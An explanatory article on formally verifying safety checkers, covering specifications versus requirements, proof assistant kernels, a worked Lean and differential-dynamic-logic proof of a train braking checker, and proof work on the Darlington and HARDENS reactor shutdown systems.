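# Formal verification of safety-critical control logic: what a proof that a checker meets its specification does and does not guarantee

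## What a checker, a specification and a machine-checked proof are

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit behaves as a precise description requires, for every input it could receive. One natural use is to verify a checker, a small program that guards a dangerous machine by reading some inputs and then allowing, blocking or overriding an action by a fixed rule. This rule is called the checker's policy, and it maps the checker's inputs to a verdict such as allow, block or shut down. The physical process being guarded, such as a reactor, train or aircraft, is called the plant. The controller is the larger component that runs the plant from moment to moment and whose actions the checker constrains.

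A reactor trip system contains a checker of this kind. The system shuts the reactor down by cutting power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core. According to a training manual from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, devices called bistables compare each sensor signal with a preset limit and switch their output when the signal passes it. Logic circuits then combine those on-off outputs to determine whether to trip. On a railway, a checker uses the train's speed and its distance to the next stop signal to work out whether the brakes can still stop the train in time, and applies them when the margin runs out. A permission rule in a computer system is also a checker, though it involves no physical process. When someone asks to open a file, the rule returns allow or deny.

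### Why the checker is small

The controller is usually far more complicated, because it has to perform well over a wide range of conditions. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting example to explain why the controller can stay unproved. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if a small proved component prevents it from adding, dropping or changing items while it rearranges them, and then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place.

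Physical plants are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, in which the checker rejects any command that might take the plant outside the region where it stays stable and accepts all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a simpler secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747.

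Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) report in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* that Canadian nuclear rules require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems. They argue that every system has a minimum complexity that no technique can remove, so designers should keep as much of it as they can out of the critical part.

Determinism also helps. If the same inputs always produce the same verdict, the policy is an ordinary mathematical function that a theorem can describe completely. But such a policy is somewhat crude. A fixed pressure limit may fail to act on a danger that takes an unusual form (a missed alarm), or it may shut down a healthy plant (a false alarm). Tightening the limit reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, up to the extreme of a checker that misses nothing because it shuts the plant down on every input.

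### Requirement, specification and world

Whether a checker makes a plant safe depends on several descriptions that are easy to run together. The usual way of separating them comes from Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. For the train, the pieces look like this:

- The requirement, R, is what must be true in the world: the train stops before the signal.
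- The specification, S, is a precise statement of what the program must output for each input: for these values of speed and distance, output "brake".
- The environment assumptions, W, are statements about the plant, sensors or users that the safety argument needs and the program cannot enforce: the wheels grip the rail, and the speed reading is accurate.
- The program, P, runs on a machine, M.

Two implications connect them:

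P running on M ⇒ S

S together with W ⇒ R

The gap between S and R exists because a program can access only a small part of the world. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a locked building. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. A computer cannot sense whether someone is authorised, but it can check a password, so the specification is that a valid password unlocks the door. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may hold in an office, but Easterbrook imagines the same system in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. There, the software meets its specification, but unauthorised people can get in.

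*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrates this with a traffic light. S is that crossing directions never show green together, and R is that crossing traffic does not collide. S ensures R only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work. Designers can remove the need for some assumptions. With a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in all directions, they need not assume mains power, and with steel walls that rise out of the road on red, they would not need to assume obedient drivers. The walls would still depend on working hardware, so designers can shorten W, the list of assumptions, but cannot eliminate it.

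A proof about a program establishes the first implication using a mathematical description of M in place of the physical machine. Whether any proof could do more is an old dispute. The second implication is also a matter of logic, so engineers who can write W and R as formulas can prove it too, as they have for braking checkers. But neither proof shows that W is true. If W is written carelessly and its statements contradict one another, the second implication can be proved for any R.

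Verification checks whether the program meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people want. Easterbrook draws the line slightly differently. He counts the step from the specification (S) and the facts about the world (W) to the requirements (R) as verification, because it could be entirely objective once someone has written all three down precisely, though he adds that people usually do this step by hand, if at all. Validation is then left with whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and facts about the world, which competent people can disagree about and no calculation can settle.

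### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks them. Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and PVS are well-known examples. The user first defines the program and states a theorem about it. The user or an automatic search procedure then builds a proof object, which is a complete record of the reasoning in a very plain language. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks this object and accepts or rejects it.

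In Lean and Rocq, this last step is a form of type checking, like the test a compiler uses to reject a program that adds a number to a word. Each proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. The Rocq manual explains that the kernel verifies that terms have the types they should. Users build proofs with commands called tactics, which may be long and full of bugs because the kernel rejects any bad proof object they produce. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. They compare the proof object to a cryptographic certificate, since a person or an AI system may need enormous effort to find it, but none of that effort needs to be trustworthy.

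Their notes include a toy permission checker that shows the whole process on a small scale. Its input is a list of decisions, each allow or deny. An empty list gives deny, and so does a list that starts with deny. A list that starts with allow gives whatever the rest of the list gives. The theorem is that a list with a deny anywhere in it always gives deny. The proof covers lists of every length by induction on the number of entries before that deny. If there are none, the list starts with deny, so the result is deny. Otherwise, the first entry is either a deny, which again gives deny, or an allow, in which case the result is the same as for the rest of the list, which is one entry shorter and for which the theorem already holds.

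The theorem is true and the kernel correctly accepts it, but the function as printed returns deny for every list. A list containing a single allow reduces to the empty list, which gives deny, and the same happens to any longer list of allows. The theorem rules out missed alarms but doesn't limit false ones, so a checker that always returns deny satisfies it. A fuller specification would also require allow for every non-empty list without a deny, and an attempt to prove that would have failed immediately. No kernel can close this kind of gap, which Freer and Subramanian themselves warn about and call specification risk.

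Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. A proof that x times y equals y times x establishes nothing about multiplication if the definition of "times" is wrong. Lean users therefore need to check both that the proof is complete and that the statement is the intended one. A built-in command helps with the first check by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that Lean inserts for an unfinished step, but the second check requires a human reader.

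### Testing and model checking

Testing runs the program on a sample of inputs. If a policy has only a few on-off inputs, every combination can be tested, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more or larger inputs. Four 16-bit sensor readings have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A policy that also depends on past readings has even more cases. Testing has the advantage over a proof that it can run the real program on the real hardware.

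Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a finite model of the system. It either establishes that no reachable state violates the property or returns a path to one that does. The model must be small enough to search, and the result holds only for the model. Automatic logic solvers are often limited to finite cases too. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), which concerns hardware that protects cryptographic secrets, compares an earlier check by two solvers, with a parameter q fixed at 5, with a Lean proof for every positive q. The Lean proof also requires trust in much less code, because each solver has hundreds of thousands of unverified lines.

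### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the running system. Avigad and colleagues use the similar phrase "trusted computing base" for the kernel alone, which suits a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem has a proof. For a checker installed in a plant, the kernel is a small part of the trusted base.

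Proof assistants keep the kernel small in different ways. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) contrasts two of them. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the system stores the full proof so that an independent program can recheck it. Under the LCF architecture, which Isabelle follows, the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system need not store the proof. PVS has no comparably small kernel, so its users also trust its built-in decision procedures.

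How much rechecking is worthwhile depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can run several independently written kernels on the proof. The manual lists risks that remain even then, including unsoundness in Lean's logic, a bug shared by all the kernels, and human error in the trusted statement.

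The trusted base grows when the theorem has to hold for a running program. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, distinguishes trusting a proof about a program from trusting the compiled program. Trusting the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler, and trusting the operating system and hardware to run its output correctly, without errors from causes such as cosmic rays. A project can also use different tools to check different steps. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the emitted design files, while separate equivalence-checking software covers later steps towards the circuit.

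*SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, counts the theorem statement as part of the trusted base because the kernel accepts a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem as easily as a proof of a useful one. The toy permission checker shows this.

### From an accepted theorem to a safe plant

Even after the kernel has accepted a theorem that a checker meets its specification, concluding that the plant is safe requires all of the following.

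1. The acceptance is genuine: the logic is sound, the kernel has no relevant bug, and the proof contains no unfinished step or unwanted axiom.
2. The code that runs is the code the theorem describes. The compiler preserved its meaning, nothing has altered it since, and no dangerous action can go around it.
3. The specification is right, so that S and W together do imply R, and R is what the people near the plant need.
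4. The sensors tell the truth about the plant.
5. The hardware executes the program as modelled, in time, and the physical process responds as modelled when the checker acts.

Engineers can prove parts of this list, and have to support the rest with measurement, testing and judgment. The items are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. One fault, called a common cause, can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, two checkers that read the same broken sensor will both be wrong, and so will two separately proved programs based on the same misreading of the requirement.

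## Proving a braking checker correct, step by step

A checker that stops a vehicle before a stop point, such as a train before a red signal, is small enough to work through in full. The controller may request acceleration at any time. Once per control cycle, the checker reads the speed and the remaining distance, then either allows acceleration or applies the brakes. The requirement is that the vehicle never passes the stop point.

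Five quantities describe the situation:

- v is the vehicle's speed.
- d is the distance left to the stop point.
- A is the greatest acceleration the vehicle can reach.
- b is the deceleration the brakes provide.
- e is the longest time between one run of the checker and the next.

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives the condition the checker should test, in an example with a car and a stoplight. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) derives the same condition for a stop sign.

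### Deriving the condition

A vehicle that brakes at b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2b. It can therefore still stop in time as long as

v² ≤ 2bd

If the checker ran continuously, it could wait until the two sides were equal and then brake. But after allowing acceleration, it cannot step in again for up to e seconds. In the worst case the vehicle accelerates at A for the whole cycle and only then starts to brake. It covers ve + Ae²/2 during the cycle and ends it at speed v + Ae, from which it needs another (v + Ae)²/2b to stop. The checker can allow acceleration only if the remaining distance covers both parts:

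d ≥ ve + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/2b

Multiplying by 2b and collecting terms gives the usual form:

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev)

For a vehicle at 20 m/s with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 400 + 7 × 4.02 = 428.14, and dividing by 2b = 10 gives about 42.8 m. The vehicle covers 2.01 m of this during the cycle, reaching 20.2 m/s, and needs the other 40.80 m to stop.

Braking immediately from 20 m/s would take 40 m, so the delay of one cycle adds 2.8 m. Quesel and colleagues warn against building the checker from the simpler condition and adding a fixed safety margin of, say, 3 m, because the extra distance grows with speed and no fixed margin is enough for every vehicle. At 40 m/s, the delay adds 5.6 m.

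The condition is also easy to omit. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System* (2009), studied a standard under which a track-side computer tells each train how far it may go. They derived a slightly more general condition, for trains that may only have to slow to a set speed by a given point. This condition was missing from the official specification, and their first model, based on that specification, did not always prevent collisions.

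### The code theorem

The policy is a single comparison. In Lean-style code it looks like this:

```lean
inductive Verdict where
  | allow
  | brake

def check (A b e v d : ℚ) : Verdict :=
  if 2*b*d ≥ v^2 + (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v)
  then .allow else .brake

theorem check_correct (A b e v d : ℚ) :
    check A b e v d = .allow ↔
      2*b*d ≥ v^2 + (A + b)*(A*e^2 + 2*e*v) := by
  unfold check
  split <;> simp_all
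```

The theorem is that the function returns "allow" exactly when the inequality holds, for all values of the five inputs. The last two lines prove this by replacing `check` with its definition and then handling the two branches of the "if" separately. ℚ stands for the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers. A program can compare fractions exactly, but no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal.

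This is the code theorem. In the terms of the reference model, it shows that the program P meets the specification S. Here the theorem nearly restates the code, because the specification is the same inequality that the code checks. A checker for a real vehicle would have longer code, perhaps with scaled integers and stored readings, which would make the theorem harder to prove and more useful.

The code theorem doesn't involve motion. Suppose an engineer enters the braking rate b as −5 instead of 5. At 20 m/s, the checker then refuses acceleration until about 39 m past the stop point, where it starts to allow it. The code theorem is still true of this checker, since it holds for every value of b, including negative ones.

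### The stopping theorem

A proof that a vehicle obeying the checker never passes the stop point must include a description of how the vehicle moves. The vehicle and checker together form a hybrid system, which combines sudden decisions by a computer with continuous physical change. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is used to prove statements about hybrid systems. Its formulas can contain small programs, and those programs can contain differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time.

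Here is Platzer's safety theorem for the car, rewritten with d for the remaining distance and with `ok` short for the checker's inequality:

```text
v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →  [ cycle* ] d ≥ 0

cycle:   ( (?ok; a := A) ∪ a := −b );
         t := 0;
         { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e }
```

The first line of the cycle is the choice between accelerating and braking. The symbol ∪ means that either option may happen, and `?ok` is a test that removes the first option when the inequality fails. So the vehicle may do either when the checker allows acceleration, and must brake when it doesn't. The second line resets a clock. In the third, the vehicle moves. Its distance shrinks at rate v, its speed changes at rate a, and the clock runs. The motion can stop at any time, and must stop before the speed becomes negative or the clock passes e.

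The star means that the cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Because a run may end at any moment during the motion, the formula covers every instant within a cycle. It says that if the vehicle starts in a state where it can still stop, d never becomes negative. This is the stopping theorem, which shows that the specification S and the environment assumptions W together imply the requirement R.

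In Platzer's version, the controller can choose only full acceleration or full braking. Quesel and colleagues allow any acceleration between those limits and keep the same test, which still works because milder acceleration leaves the vehicle slower and further back than the worst case the test already covers. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the controller chooses, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this to let a neural network choose.

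### The loop invariant

A vehicle may go through thousands of cycles, too many to check one by one, so the proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that the vehicle can still stop in the distance left, or v² ≤ 2bd with v ≥ 0. The requirement itself, d ≥ 0, is too weak to be the invariant, because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with 1 m left satisfies it but is about to violate it.

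The theorem assumes that the invariant holds at the start. A vehicle parked anywhere before the stop point satisfies the invariant because v is zero. Platzer also proves that braking keeps the vehicle short of the stop point if and only if v² ≤ 2bd, so the assumption excludes only vehicles that no checker could stop in time.

**A cycle of braking.** After s seconds of braking, the speed is v − bs and the remaining distance is d − vs + bs²/2. Substituting these into 2bd − v² gives

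2b(d − vs + bs²/2) − (v − bs)² = 2bd − v²

The quantity does not change during braking, so if it was at least zero before, it still is. Once the vehicle has stopped, neither speed nor distance changes.

**A cycle of acceleration.** After s seconds at full acceleration, where s is at most e, the speed is v + As and the remaining distance is d − vs − As²/2. The vehicle can still stop from there if

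2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(As² + 2sv)

This is the checker's inequality with s in place of e. The right-hand side grows with s, so if the inequality holds for a full cycle, it also holds for any shorter time. The checker tested it for the full cycle before allowing acceleration, so the invariant still holds even if the next cycle comes early.

The invariant v² ≤ 2bd implies the requirement. Since v² is never negative and b is positive, d ≥ 0, which means the vehicle has not passed the stop point.

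With the numbers used earlier, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with 42.9 m left. The checker allows acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle may be travelling at 20.2 m/s with 40.89 m left. Accelerating for another cycle and then braking to a stop would take 43.6 m, so the checker brakes now. The vehicle needs 40.80 m to stop, which leaves about 9 cm.

### KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for differential dynamic logic. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues describe it in *KeYmaera X* (2015) as a complete rewrite of KeYmaera, an earlier tool with no small kernel. Given a loop and an invariant, KeYmaera X splits the proof into the same parts as above, labelled the base case, the induction step and the use case. It can also search for an invariant, but people who know the design can often supply a better one.

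For motion at constant acceleration, the prover can solve the differential equations and replace them with formulas for speed and distance, as in the proof above. This leaves only statements about inequalities between real numbers, which known procedures can always decide. These procedures can be very slow, because their worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Quesel and colleagues therefore recommend using a simple range of possible decelerations instead of a detailed braking model with separate terms for friction and air drag.

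Many differential equations have no convenient solution. For these, dL has a method called differential induction, which uses only rates of change. While the vehicle brakes, for example, 2bd and v² both change at a rate of −2bv, so the difference between them stays constant. This proves the braking case without a formula for the vehicle's future position.

Fulton and colleagues put the kernel at about 1,700 lines of code, and the KeYmaera X website now gives 2,000. As in Isabelle, only the kernel can create a proved statement. But KeYmaera X relies on outside programs such as Mathematica for real-number arithmetic, so the trusted base also includes these programs. Fulton and colleagues note that users can check the same arithmetic statements with several programs to gain more confidence in the answers.

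People have used both tools on much larger examples. Platzer and Quesel used the earlier tool to prove their train protocol safe almost automatically, once they had found the missing conditions. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove the safety of the rules for motion along a lane in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for self-driving cars.

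### What the proof adds to testing

As Platzer observes, one bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but no finite number of good runs can show that it is safe, because there are infinitely many situations to test. For example, with A, b and e as above, a checker that allows acceleration whenever the vehicle has its braking distance plus a fixed margin of 3 m works at every speed up to about 21 m/s but can fail at higher speeds. Someone could run millions of tests at city speeds and never see a failure.

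The same checker is unsafe at 40 m/s, but many test runs at that speed would still pass. The vehicle overruns only if it starts a cycle with between 3 and 5.6 m to spare beyond the braking distance and uses up that spare distance before the next check. Full acceleration uses it up in about half a cycle to a full cycle, and if the vehicle has less than 4 m to spare, holding 40 m/s is enough to use it up before the next check. A proof attempt would find the problem even if nobody thought to test that speed, because the prover must establish the inequality for all speeds.

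A failed proof can also suggest how to repair the design. Quesel and colleagues removed the condition for accelerating from their stop-sign example and tried to prove it safe anyway. They were left with an unproved statement that the braking rate must be at least the square of the speed divided by twice the remaining distance. This basic stopping condition showed them what the design was missing.

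The proof also covers any number of cycles and any values of A, b and e that meet its assumptions. A manufacturer that fits weaker brakes can enter a smaller b and keep the same theorem, whereas test results for the old brakes would no longer apply.

A checker that never let the vehicle move would also satisfy the stopping theorem, so Platzer states a second property, that the car can get past any given point if the stoplight is far enough away. Platzer and Quesel prove a similar property for trains. They also show that their condition is sharp, meaning that any less cautious test would let some train accelerate when it should not.

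Even so, the checker gives some false alarms because it assumes full acceleration regardless of what the controller requests. A vehicle that would only hold 20 m/s for one more cycle needs 42.0 m, but the checker starts braking it at 42.8 m. A checker that also reads the requested acceleration would avoid this, but it would be slightly more complicated.

### The assumptions behind the stopping theorem

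The code theorem holds whatever the vehicle does. The stopping theorem depends on several claims about the world:

- **The readings of v and d are exact.** If the speed sensor reads low, the checker may brake too late.
- **The brakes deliver at least b whenever the checker calls for them.** Stronger brakes do no harm, as Quesel and colleagues prove, but weaker ones break the argument. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes checks that can detect, while the system is running, that its behaviour no longer fits the model.
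- **The vehicle never accelerates faster than A.** This has to include any help from a downhill slope.
- **No more than e seconds pass between one decision and the next.** The model treats decisions as instantaneous, so e has to include the time for computing the verdict and for the brakes to respond.
- **The arithmetic is exact.** The model uses real numbers. The rational numbers in the code agree with them, but a processor with fixed-size integers can overflow when it squares the speed.
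- **The stop point does not move closer, and the vehicle starts where it can still stop.**

Some of these assumptions are easy to find in the formula, such as the limit t ≤ e. The assumption of exact readings is harder to spot, because the formula uses the single letter v for both the true speed and the sensor's reading. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024) use separate variables for the two in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*. They model a working sensor as an explicit step that sets the reading equal to the true value, and they can change that step to study what happens when the reading is wrong.

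An assumption can also be reasonable by itself and still undermine the proof. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from automated driving. In its model, an obstacle may take a new position in every cycle, but only where the vehicle still has room to brake. This seems reasonable, since no checker could prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The paper then adds a faulty checker that checks only one cycle ahead and allows acceleration if the vehicle won't reach the obstacle before the next check. With the braking numbers used above, it would allow a vehicle at 20 m/s to accelerate when it is just over 2 m from the obstacle.

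KeYmaera X accepted a proof that this faulty checker is safe. If a car is at rest 1 m from an obstacle, with one-second cycles and brakes that deliver 3 m/s², the checker lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s². After one second, the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, and it needs 0.54 m to stop. But the model does not allow an obstacle to be that close at the start of a cycle, so the obstacle has to move away. The crash therefore never happens in the model, and the prover correctly reports that the formula is true.

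The proof used the weak invariant that the car has not yet passed the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues show that an invariant rules out this kind of mistake if it guarantees that the obstacle is also allowed to stay where it is. With the invariant v² ≤ 2bd, which guarantees this, the proof of the faulty checker fails, while the proof of a checker that uses the full braking condition succeeds. They also applied their test to Platzer and Quesel's train model and found that the model does not have this fault.

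## Reactor shutdown systems verified by proof

The braking checker makes a single comparison involving one speed and one distance. A reactor shutdown system monitors many quantities, stores some of its earlier results, and must keep working when some of its sensors fail. Designers handle failed sensors by measuring the same quantity with several sensors and combining the readings by vote.

### Two-out-of-four voting

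In two-out-of-four voting, four separate channels each measure the same quantity, such as coolant pressure, and compare it with the same limit. A channel votes to trip when its reading passes the limit, and the reactor trips if at least two channels vote to trip.

If one vote were enough, any faulty sensor could shut down the reactor. Unnecessary shutdowns are expensive because coal or gas plants have to replace the lost power (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012, *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*). If all four votes were necessary, one dead channel could prevent a shutdown in an emergency.

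A faulty channel can be stuck at "trip" or stuck at "no trip". The table shows how many votes the healthy channels then have to supply.

| Faulty channels | Votes needed from healthy channels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | Correct |
| 1 stuck at no trip | 2 of 3 | Correct |
| 2 stuck at no trip | 2 of 2 | Correct |
| 3 stuck at no trip | 2, but only 1 is left | Missed alarm |
| 1 stuck at trip | 1 of 3 | Correct |
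| 1 stuck at trip, 1 at no trip | 1 of 2 | Correct |
| 1 stuck at trip, 2 at no trip | 1 of 1 | Correct |
| 2 stuck at trip | 0 | False alarm |

So the vote is correct as long as at most one channel is stuck at trip and at most two are stuck at no trip. A channel with a drifting sensor counts as stuck at whichever wrong output it currently gives. The table also assumes that the healthy channels agree. Near the limit they may not, and the trip can then come slightly early or late.

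Claims like these are easy to prove in Lean:

```lean
def trip (a b c d : Bool) : Bool :=
  (a && b) || (a && c) || (a && d) ||
  (b && c) || (b && d) || (c && d)

theorem one_stuck_at_trip (b c d : Bool) :
    trip true b c d = (b || c || d) := by
  cases b <;> cases c <;> cases d <;> rfl

theorem two_stuck_at_no_trip (c d : Bool) :
    trip false false c d = (c && d) := by
  cases c <;> cases d <;> rfl
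```

According to the theorem `one_stuck_at_trip`, if channel a always votes to trip, a trip vote from any other channel is enough to cause a trip. But four votes have only 16 combinations, so testing them all would show the same thing. The logic of a real shutdown system is much harder to test in full.

### The Darlington shutdown systems

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two shutdown systems, which were the first in Canada to be controlled by computers. They are separate from the computers that run the reactor. Each system has three channels, each with an identical trip computer. The two systems differ in their hardware, programming languages, development teams and methods of stopping the reactor.

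The original software was not designed to be formally verified. To get permission to operate the station, its owner, Ontario Hydro, had to write mathematical specifications for software that already existed, which was difficult and costly. Without formal verification, even a minor change could lead to another expensive round of testing and review before the regulator approved it. In the 1990s, Ontario Hydro therefore redesigned the software for both systems and made proof part of the development process.

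The engineers wrote the requirements as tables. Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001), in *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification*, give a simplified table for a pressure trip:

| Pressure | Output |
|---|---|
| 2400 or less | Not tripped |
| Between 2400 and 2450 | Same as last time |
| 2450 or more | Tripped |

The middle row stops the output from flickering when the pressure hovers around the limit. It also makes the output depend on earlier pressures. At 2430, the system is tripped if the pressure has fallen from 2450, but not if it has risen from 2400.

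A table defines a function only if its rows don't overlap and together cover every input. PVS automatically generates both conditions for each table, and the user has to prove any that PVS cannot. Custom tools extracted the tables from the project's word-processor files, so reactor experts, programmers and verifiers all worked from the same documents, and only the verifiers had to learn PVS.

### The four-variable model

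To compare the requirements with the software design, the engineers used a model that David Parnas and Jan Madey published in 1995. It has four groups of variables:

- The monitored quantities, M, are physical quantities that the system measures, such as coolant temperature.
- The inputs, I, are the values that the software receives.
- The outputs, O, are the values that the software produces.
- The controlled quantities, C, are the things in the plant that the system changes.

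Five relations connect them:

- NAT contains the combinations of monitored and controlled quantities that nature allows.
- REQ contains the combinations that the requirements allow.
- IN describes how sensors and converters turn monitored quantities into inputs.
- SOF describes how the software turns inputs into outputs.
- OUT describes how the output hardware turns outputs into controlled quantities.

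For example, Lawford and Wassyng describe a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin. A sensor turns the temperature into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2785. IN describes these two steps. The software then converts 2785 back to 500 kelvin, which is the first step of SOF.

The software is acceptable if the following holds for all values of m, i, o and c:

```text
IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c)  →  REQ(m, c)
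```

In other words, the requirements must permit anything the sensors, software and output hardware can do together in the real world. In the reference model's terms, REQ is the requirement R, while IN, OUT and NAT are environment assumptions. Software that produced no output would satisfy this formula trivially, so SOF must also give an output for every input it can receive.

Darlington used a simpler version in which each relation is a function, so that each input has exactly one result:

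REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The right-hand side means applying IN, then SOF, then OUT. NAT is missing, so the two sides must match for every reading, including readings that no real reactor could produce. This is stricter than Parnas and Madey's condition, but the engineers don't have to justify a model of the reactor.

The full equation was too large to prove in one piece, so the verifiers split it into blocks. For each block they wrote a translation from the quantities in the requirements to the corresponding quantities in the design. They then had to prove in PVS that applying the requirement and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the inputs and applying the design. If a translation turned every result into the same value, any design would pass this test, so a separate condition requires the translation of the final outputs to be reversible.

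### What the Darlington proofs found and what they left out

Lawford and colleagues describe three cases from the project, in simplified form, where a proof failed.

Some trip rules apply only when the reactor is near full power. The software switches such a rule on when power reaches one threshold and off when it falls to a lower one. The requirements had a separate table for each rule, but a developer replaced these with one general table that took the two thresholds as inputs. PVS could not prove that the table's entries never overlap, because nothing in the design required the switch-on threshold to be higher. If the power and both thresholds are equal, the table gives both true and false. The developer had assumed the right order without writing it down, and someone who reused the routine later might not have known about the assumption. Once the assumption was part of the definition,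 PVS proved the table consistent and required a proof that the thresholds were in the right order wherever another part of the design used the table.

The proof for the pressure trip failed for a less serious reason. The requirement treats pressure as a real number, but the software receives it rounded down to a whole number. Suppose the system has tripped and the pressure drops to 2400.5. Under the requirement, the system should stay tripped, but the software receives 2400 and clears the trip. No design could have passed, because the software receives 2400 for both 2400 and 2400.5, and the requirement calls for a different output in each case. The sensors are only accurate to within 5 units, so the design was acceptable and the theorem was stricter than necessary. The tools could not express tolerances, so engineers had to argue this point by hand.

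The last case was a real design error. Every five seconds, the trip computer transmits a flag that should be true if the pressure trip was active at any time since the last transmission. The design cleared the flag at each transmission even if the trip was still active. The next pass through the program would set the flag again if the pressure was 2450 or more, but nothing would set it again between 2400 and 2450, so the computer could keep reporting no trip while the system was tripped. The verifiers found this before anyone had written the code. Lawford and colleagues say that thorough testing should also have found it, but only with an input sequence unlikely in normal operation.

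The project finished in early 1999. Without comments and blank lines, one system had about 12,000 lines of code and the other about 17,000. Each system needed around 400 pages of requirements, over 500 pages of design and over 600 pages of verification report, and most of the effort went into writing these documents. Engineers who had taken a week-long course did the PVS work fairly quickly, and the block proofs took one person less than two weeks per system.

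Lawford and Wassyng report that PVS verified only roughly 70% of the design's more than 200 blocks. Engineers wrote careful arguments by hand for the rest, which involved timing and the order in which the main program runs its parts. They also handled tolerances and rounding in arithmetic by hand. The PVS theorems cover only the design document, so a separate table-based check, together with testing, compared the code with that design.

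The engineers repeated by hand everything they had done with the tools. As Lawford and Wassyng explain, a regulator gives little credit to a tool if a single bug in it could hide an error. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different tools in future instead of repeating the work by hand. The automated proofs were still useful because the team could rerun all of them overnight after any change to the documents and see which ones failed.

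### HARDENS

Darlington's theorems connected requirements to a software design. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, commissioned a demonstration reactor trip system called HARDENS from Galois, a formal methods company. Galois tried to extend that connection to the code and the processor. It wanted to show what a regulator could expect from a design built together with the evidence for its correctness, and it completed the work in nine months.

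According to the project repository, Galois' *HARDENS*, the engineers first turned the NRC's request and industry standards, both in ordinary English, into more structured descriptions. They then wrote the formal requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that gives restricted English sentences an exact logical meaning. Automatic solvers checked that the requirements were complete, did not contradict one another, and were realisable, meaning that some system could meet them all whatever inputs it received.

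Next, the engineers wrote a model of the whole system in Cryptol, a language Galois originally designed for cryptography. An engineer can run a Cryptol model like a program and prove theorems about it. They turned the FRET requirements into theorems about this model. This step addresses the gap between the requirements and the design, as the block theorems did at Darlington.

For some critical components, Galois then generated C code and circuit descriptions automatically from the Cryptol model. Programmers also wrote C versions by hand. Galois used two tools, SAW and Frama-C, to verify the implementations against the model and against one another. SAW, another Galois product, converts a program into a mathematical formula and uses solvers to look for any input on which the program differs from the Cryptol model. Frama-C checks C code against conditions that programmers write alongside each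 function.

Using both generated and handwritten versions partly protects the system against a fault in either one, but a mistake in the Cryptol model they share would be a common cause of failure.

The last part of the verification covered the processor, a simple open-source design that follows RISC-V, a public instruction set. Galois used a tool called Yosys to check the processor's circuit description against a formal specification of those instructions. This checks that the processor carries out each instruction as a programmer would expect, which most software proofs assume.

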